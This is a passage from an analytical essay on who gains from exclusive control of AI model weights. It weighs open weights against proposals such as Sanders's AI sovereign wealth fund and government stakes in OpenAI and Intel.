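A company that builds its product on a closed model may have to compete with its supplier. A start-up selling a coding assistant that runs on Claude, for instance, competes with Anthropic's own Claude Code. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) explains that a model's owner could move such a customer back in the queue, slow its answers or change who qualifies for a service. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, and the owner could plausibly blame limited capacity or safety concerns.

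The evidence on concentration is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that Google's and Anthropic's models together produced over half of OpenRouter's tokens until September 2025, but that the leading model usually held first place for only a few months. None of the ten most used models in December had existed in February. But only ten companies offered closed models there, and no new company had joined them since April, while 75 offered open-weight models. This suggests that customers can easily switch between leading models, but that few new companies can become leaders. High training costs explain at least part of the difficulty for new companies, so publishing today's weights would not by itself produce many more frontier labs.

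These are shares of one marketplace, whose users are mostly app developers. According to *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of data on companies, studies of AI can reach different conclusions depending on whether they measure invention, use or investors' expectations.

### Writers and workers

The roughly $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books equals about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The money compensates for the piracy, so writers whose work the company acquired lawfully get none of it. Ending exclusive control would not pay them either, because companies hosting the weights would sell answers at close to cost and have very little to share. Writers who want royalties may therefore be better off if the lab keeps control of its weights and the rent it earns from them, provided they have a legal claim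 against it.

Timcke argues in *The Enclosure of the Mind* that "Capital is gaining access to skill without granting labour access to capital." Anthropic's compute costs were 55 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. At that rate, if a firm spends $100 on Claude instead of paying it to an analyst, about $55 goes on chips, data centres and power. Some of that $55 pays chip makers' workers, so it does not measure capital's share of the income, but capital probably receives a larger share than if the analyst were paid the $100.

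Employers do not seem to be using AI mainly in that way so far. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that the gains came mostly from new products and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. A growing firm can still pay a smaller share of its income in wages.

Freely available weights would make it cheaper to replace workers such as translators, but also cheaper for a laid-off analyst to start a business alone. Exclusive control harms workers most if their former employers can afford the best models and the workers cannot.

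### Countries without a frontier lab

Most countries have no frontier lab, so they pay foreign companies for access and collect little of the profit. In an article on distillation, the Indian newspaper Business Standard describes India's dilemma. Cheap copies of frontier models let its start-ups, researchers and public institutions do more, but India depends on foreign labs continuing to invest, and the copies may lack safety guardrails.

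Open weights also protect a country from losing access because of a foreign government's decision, as Anthropic's customers did in June. But India would still have to buy the chips to run them, and several countries now need an American licence to import advanced chips. A country that has data centres but no lab therefore gains far more from open weights than one that has neither.

### How each ground divides gains and losses

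The five grounds for exclusive control put the gains and losses in different places.

| Ground | Who ends up holding control | Who pays | Who is shut out | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | The lab that trained the model; the earliest buyers of chips | Latecomers | People who want a copy; later bidders for the same chips | For weights, when the secret gets out; for chips, when they wear out or the lease ends |
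| Labour | The lab, through its employees, though writers have a rival claim | Customers, and writers who worked unpaid | People who copy the file, but not rivals who train their own | No fixed date; sooner if exclusion leaves others worse off |
| Investment | The company that financed the model | Customers, through prices above running cost | People who could pay the running cost but not the price | When the company has recovered its costs, allowing for risk |
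| State grant | Whoever meets the statute's conditions first | Customers, during the term | Anyone without permission, including strangers | On a date fixed by law |
| State licence | Every applicant that passes, which may mean only large firms | Developers, then their customers | Firms that cannot afford to comply; users of refused models | When the licence expires or officials withdraw it |

Latecomers lose much more when first use gives exclusive control of chips than when it gives exclusive control of weights. Even Anthropic is a latecomer for part of its compute supply, as its spending on short-term compute shows.

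It is least certain who would hold exclusive control if the ground for it is labour, because a court that took this ground seriously might have to divide the title between the lab and the people who wrote the training text. The labour ground also does not stop rivals from learning from the model's answers, so customers might not pay a high price for long.

The need to recover investment justifies exclusive control only until the company has recovered it. Outsiders cannot tell when that happens, and the company can always say that it needs the income for the next model. In practice, control justified this way loses its value when rivals catch up.

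A state grant has a known end date, so customers can predict how long they will pay more and rivals can prepare to copy. The main danger is that holders will persuade legislators to extend the term, as copyright owners have done.

A state licence can favour large firms through delay as well as compliance costs, because waiting for approval hurts a newcomer more. Suppose a start-up rents chips for $500 million a year and must wait 30 days for officials to test its first model. It pays about $41 million for chips in that time and earns nothing, while an established lab keeps selling its older models. The newcomer's investors will demand a higher return for that risk, and some will prefer to back the established lab.

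### Users may keep most of the gain

Supporters of exclusive control can point out that closed models have become much cheaper. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and by early 2026 Google charged $0.10 for a model at least as good, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of ability fell by a factor of up to 31 a year, and slightly faster for closed models than for open-weight ones. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

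Users may also get far more from models than they pay for. Nagle and Yue cite a survey-based estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that chatbots were worth $97 billion to consumers beyond their price. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $18 billion in 2025, so even if the estimate were double the true value, users would still have gained more than the two companies received.

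The public can gain even when developers keep exclusive control of their models, but this does not show that exclusion is necessary for those gains. Some of them come from competition with developers who publish their weights. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* dates a shift towards price cuts driven by competition to May 2024, when DeepSeek started a price war and OpenAI was about to launch a cheap model, GPT-4o mini. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight models limit what closed sellers can charge even when customers do not switch, because they could. If every developer kept its weights secret, labs would still compete with each other, but customers would lose the cheapest alternative.

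### Free copying and the owners of chips

If Anthropic published the weights of its best model tomorrow, anyone could host it, but the shortage of chips would keep the price well above the running cost. Much of the income Anthropic now earns by keeping the weights private would go to cloud companies, and through them to makers of chips and memory.

Chip owners have an interest in free weights, since customers who pay nothing for a model can spend more on running it. *Vibe Coding* notes that Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA were among about fifty organisations that signed July's letter in favour of open weights. This interest does not explain every signature, because OpenAI also signed and it rents most of its compute.

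If anyone could copy the weights, only part of the developer's profit would shift to chip owners. A university with idle chips could run the model without paying anyone a margin, and competition among dozens of hosts would keep each from charging much more than the others for the same speed and quality. Chip owners' gains would also shrink as new factories ended the shortage, whereas a developer could still keep its weights secret. Users would therefore gain something from free copying now and much more once chips are plentiful.

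## Proposals to give the public a share

Free copying would make AI cheaper for its users but pay nothing to people who don't use it. A translator who has lost her clients may need an income more than a cheaper subscription. Politicians as far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump, and some AI companies, have therefore suggested that the public should own part of the companies that build and run the models.

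### Four reasons for collective ownership

Furendal gives four reasons for collective ownership of AI, two concerning justice and two concerning democracy. He uses "collective ownership" for anything from a public fund that holds shares to a nationalised lab.

One argument for giving the public a share is that companies owe compensation for enclosing a commons of inherited writing and pictures when they made their models. Furendal accepts that a cash grant funded by taxes could provide this compensation just as well as shares could.

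Another argument for giving the public shares concerns the welfare state. Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages, so if AI replaces many workers, they will have more people to support and less money to do it with. They could tax capital or land more heavily instead, and Furendal thinks this might work. But he sees a political advantage in shares, because many people feel that taxes take what others have earned, while dividends already belong to the shareholder. That advantage shrinks if the state takes the shares by force, since the previous owners would object to that as much as to a tax.

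The democratic argument for giving the public a share is that a few executives, engineers and shareholders decide how AI develops, while the consequences reach everyone. Voters can respond through legislation, but Furendal doubts that this is enough, since no electorate gave those executives a mandate. He draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued in 1985 that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing businesses. Dahl's argument applies to supermarkets as much as to AI labs, so anyone who wants elected representatives to run AI labs but not supermarkets needs a reason to treat AI differently.

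Furendal is most persuaded by the worry that AI companies could become powerful enough to weaken democracy. They can lobby, and even without lobbying they restrict what governments do, because politicians who want jobs and investment hesitate to tax or regulate firms that could go elsewhere. Paying the public a share of the profits would leave that power in place, and the companies might use it to undermine the regulations meant to contain it. Taxes might satisfy the arguments from justice, but if Furendal is right about power, someone other than the current owners has to own part of the companies.

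But a government too weak to regulate a company is probably too weak to take its shares, so the argument works only if the government acts early. Moving power to the state also doesn't make it less concentrated. Furendal himself warns that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership where the state is not democratically controlled. Governments could instead spread power by breaking up companies or getting weights released.

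### Charging rent for data

Thomas Paine made a similar argument about land in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He held that the earth was originally everyone's common property. Farmers deserve the value their cultivation adds, but because that improvement can't be separated from the land, they end up owning the land too, and everyone else loses access to it. He concluded that landowners owe everyone else a ground rent. Paine wanted to collect it through a 10 per cent tax on inherited property and pay every person a lump sum at 21 and a yearly income from the age of 50.

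By the same reasoning, an AI company may keep what its engineers add but owes rent for the human writing it trained on. A government could charge for each gigabyte of training data and divide the proceeds equally among everyone. The company would owe the money even if it made no profit, so it could not avoid paying by spending all its income on its next model.

The comparison with land has the same weakness as other claims about a data commons, because copying the web leaves it there for everyone else. The public cannot use the finished model, however, so a charge on closed models might fit Paine's reasoning better than a charge on data. A charge per gigabyte would also be the same for spam as for a novel, and developers could reduce it by training on synthetic data.

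Data rent is also unlikely to fund much of an income. The United States has about 340 million residents, so paying each of them $820 a year would take about $279 billion. If 20 companies a year trained large models, each would owe about $14 billion, more than 28 times Epoch AI's estimate of what it cost to train Grok 4. Companies could more easily afford a charge of $85 million per model, but it would pay each resident only $5 a year.

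### Proposals from politicians and companies

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would pledge to give away a share of their future AI profits. Furendal expected it to "remain an empty promise", because companies such as OpenAI had already retreated from their early ideals.

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in their own shares. The tax would cover companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts, including those that run data centres or supply computing infrastructure. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, partly in cash to the public. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split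 them off. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would choose them from a list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate approval, and no more than four could belong to one party.

Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse in early January, when the new Congress begins. Sanders could reintroduce it if Democrats win majorities, but Trump could veto it.

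OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. Industry supporters favour much smaller stakes than Sanders does, typically 1 to 5 per cent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of the company (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Miami Herald describes an earlier version in which OpenAI and other AI companies would donate shares to start a fund.

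Trump said in June that public stakes in AI companies could be "a beautiful thing". In an interview on 28 September he ruled out nationalising the labs, but when asked about taking shares in them he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan adds that Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. In November Trump raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia, though by early December nobody had proposed it to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

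His model is the federal stake in Intel. In August 2025 the government took 9.9 per cent of the chip maker in return for $8.9 billion in federal support, most of which it had already awarded but not paid. It has since bought stakes in many more companies, a number that CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* calls unprecedented. The Intel stake is a precedent for public ownership but not for a public dividend, because the government has not divided the gains among residents.

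India may also take a stake in Sarvam, an Indian company that trains language models, which would give taxpayers some return on its public support for domestic developers. Unlike Sanders's tax, the stake could be part of an ordinary exchange in which the company gets something it wants.

### What each person would receive

A fund meant to last can pay out only a small part of its value each year, with 4 per cent a common rule of thumb. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its March funding round and $1.25 trillion by November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

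| Public holding | Value | Per US resident | Yearly payment at 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of OpenAI, March valuation | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5 per cent of OpenAI, November valuation | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| The Intel stake, late October | $41 billion | $121 | $5 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |

The 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would pay each resident about enough for one coffee a year. It would matter as income only if OpenAI became many times more valuable, and even at a valuation of $10 trillion it would pay about $59 a year.

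Sanders's fund would pay much more, mainly because it would take half of many companies. With OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, half of each would total $1.5 trillion, or about a fifth of the fund's $7 trillion. The rest would have to come from other companies, presumably including chip makers and cloud providers. Including them makes economic sense, because during a chip shortage much of the extra profit goes to whoever owns the chips.

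*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, promises everyone in America more than $1,000 to start with, because the bill uses a payout rate of 5 per cent instead of 4. But the summary also lists health care, education and housing as uses of the same payout, and giving everyone $1,000 in cash would leave almost nothing for them.

The $7 trillion figure also depends on investors valuing the companies as highly after the tax as before it. They might value them less, because commissioners with aims other than profit would hold half the votes.

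### If share prices fall

A fund that owns half a company bears half of any fall in its price. Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear any losses and the government would not. The government could not lose money it had put in, because it would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund's payments to the public could still fall. The government's Intel stake was worth as much as $61 billion before a selloff cut it to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. A fall of the same proportion would cut the yearly payment from Sanders's fund by a third, from about $820 to about $550. People who relied on the money might face that cut during a recession caused by the same crash.

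The link to share prices is also the best argument for holding AI shares in particular. If AI takes over much of the work people do, the companies selling it will probably become more valuable, so payments would rise when displaced workers needed them most. If AI falls short of expectations, payments would fall, but fewer people would have lost their jobs to it.

### People outside the United States

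Under every American proposal, people outside the United States would get nothing, although they wrote much of the text the models were trained on and buy much of the output. OpenAI's proposal refers to citizens, so it might also exclude foreigners living in the United States. Furendal notes that nationalising the American companies might empower Americans but would leave most of the world without influence.

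A fund that pays only Americans is hard to justify by appealing to common inheritance. Sanders says that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", and Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity. If his fund belonged to all 8.2 billion people, each would own about $850 and receive $34 a year. A Kenyan programmer whose forum answers helped to train a model has as good a claim to a share as a programmer in Ohio. The argument that AI will weaken the welfare state avoids this problem, because governments support their own residents and each could tax AI companies on sales in its own country.

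### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owned shares in AI companies would also decide which of their models were safe to release. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help that company grow. If Sanders's fund owned half of Anthropic, and the shares fell by 10 per cent after officials suspended the company's best model over a safety problem, the fund would lose $87.5 billion, or about $257 for every resident.

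The US government already has a conflict of this kind. Stan reports that it takes a cut of some of Nvidia's chip sales while its officials decide which chips Nvidia may export.

Supporters can reply that every government has a financial interest in the companies it regulates, because it taxes them. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, so the Treasury already has a larger claim on a profitable lab's income than a 5 per cent shareholder would. But if customers leave Anthropic for OpenAI, the government can collect from OpenAI much of the tax it loses from Anthropic. If it owned shares only in OpenAI, it would gain from approving OpenAI's models quickly and Anthropic's slowly. A fund that held the same fraction of every lab would have no reason to favour any one of them, though it would still gain from lax rules for the whole industry.

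Sanders would give control of the shares to commissioners who do not regulate models. This separates control of the shares from regulation, but it moves part of the conflict inside the commission, whose members would have to promote public safety, fair competition, worker welfare and the environment as well as the fund's solvency. Norway largely avoids the conflict by investing its oil fund only abroad, in companies it does not regulate. An American fund could gradually exchange its AI shares for a broad portfolio, but it would then give up its votes in AI companies and its protection against job losses.

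Public stakes also risk corruption. *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) objects that a state that owns some companies in a market puts their competitors at a disadvantage, and quotes a warning from two Carnegie Endowment researchers that a fund could reward the president's friends. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes and points out that European governments own all or part of companies such as Volkswagen and Renault. It also criticizes Trump for buying stakes with almost no public debate. That criticism of his method is fair, but a statute with published rules, as Sanders proposes, would answer much of it.

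### Compensation for the shareholders

The Takings Clause, which *Monsanto* applied to trade secrets, requires the government to pay for property it takes. Taxes normally require no compensation, so Sanders's bill depends partly on whether a court would treat taking half of a company's shares as a tax.

Sanders's bill calls the measure an excise tax, but it would take particular property from particular owners, whereas an ordinary tax lets people decide how to raise the cash. That makes it look more like the government's demand for growers' raisins in *Horne*, which the Supreme Court treated as a taking. Wilkins and Tucker acknowledge that critics on the right already call the plan unconstitutional.

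If the government had to pay the full price, the plan would lose most of its purpose. Seven trillion dollars is more than the federal government collects in a year. If it borrowed the money at 4 per cent, the interest would use up a 4 per cent payout, and the public would gain only if the shares returned more than that.

A company can give its shares away without compensation, which makes OpenAI's offer legally simpler. But it can be hard to tell whether a company has agreed freely. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors in March 2026 over the government's stake, according to The D&O Diary (2026). *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes unsealed board papers in which a Commerce Department lawyer warns Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's lawyers dispute Paisner's account and say the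 company negotiated a deal that benefited both sides, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*.

A donated stake also carries risks for the public, because AI companies might expect lighter regulation in return, or a rescue if they run out of money. Fortune (2026) called a government stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That is a strong objection to buying shares but a weaker one to receiving them for free. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still bail them out, and would face more pressure to do so if every voter owned a share.

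### A share of the profit without control

The government's stake in Intel is passive, with no seat on the board and no special right to information. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI on the same terms would give the public a little money but no say over which models OpenAI builds or who may use them. It would therefore do nothing about the concentration of power, which is Furendal's main concern.

Governments can also influence companies without owning shares. In November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump intervened, although the government owned no part of the company. The government's power over Nvidia comes largely from export licences, and a passive stake would add little to it.

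Sanders's fund would have real control, since half the votes is enough to block any decision that shareholders vote on. But Anthropic plans to pay no dividends, and if other labs do the same, the fund would have to sell shares, and so give up votes, to make its payments. Paying out 5 per cent of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year, nearly three times what OpenAI raised in its March round. If the fund sold 5 per cent of its holding each year, its share of the companies would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent in ten years.

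### Taxes, cheap access and shorter control

The earlier example of a model that cost $40 million to train shows how stakes compare with other ways of sharing the gains. Running the model cost $2 a year per subscriber, and a sole seller charged $6. Suppose the company has now recovered its training cost. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Policy | Private owners | Public fund or Treasury | Users | Value nobody receives |
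|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The public owns half the company | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The government taxes half the profit | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| People priced out can subscribe for $2 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Exclusive control ends | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

The stake and the tax give the same result, because a company that keeps half its profit still earns the most by charging $6. The public gets part of the rent, but four million people still go without the model, and exclusion still harms them.

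The stake and the tax on rent differ mainly in timing. A fund that owned half the company from the start would take half its profits before it had recovered the $40 million, so the private investors would wait five years instead of two and a half. A tax on rent can begin after the company recovers its costs. Australia taxes offshore petroleum in roughly this way, letting companies recover their costs with an allowance for interest first. Sanders's tax would apply once a company reached $200 million in annual receipts, even if it had not recovered its costs. Under this tax, an investor who needed a start-up to be worth $2 billion to justify the risk would need it to be worth $4 billion. The Center Square reports a similar complaint from analysts, who expect the bill to push AI companies abroad. The bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, but they would not stop someone from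 founding a new company in another country.

If companies may deduct everything they spend on the next model, a tax on rent would collect nothing for now from a lab like Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the third quarter. Shares would immediately give the public a claim on part of the company's expected future profit. This is the best argument for a stake over a tax, particularly if the labs become too powerful to tax before they make a profit.

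Cheap access would help people who are priced out without reducing the company's income, but only if the company could tell them apart from customers who would have paid $6. A government could limit the cheap rate to schools, clinics and people on low incomes, or run its own service on an open-weight model. Furendal mentions such a "public option", with fixed prices and guaranteed quality. The service would still need chips, and during a shortage each subsidised user would take chip time from someone else.

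Ending exclusive control sooner would benefit users the most. It would also help users abroad, whom a national fund would leave out, and directly weaken the companies' power. But secrecy has no fixed term that a government could shorten, so the government would have to make companies release their weights. Releasing some models could be dangerous, and until chips were plentiful, much of the gain would go to chip owners. People who don't use AI would gain little from lower prices, so a tax or a fund would help them more.

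A public stake might also make exclusive control harder to end. If the public owned half the companies, releasing their weights would reduce the value of the public's shares, and people who relied on the yearly payment would have a reason to vote against a release.
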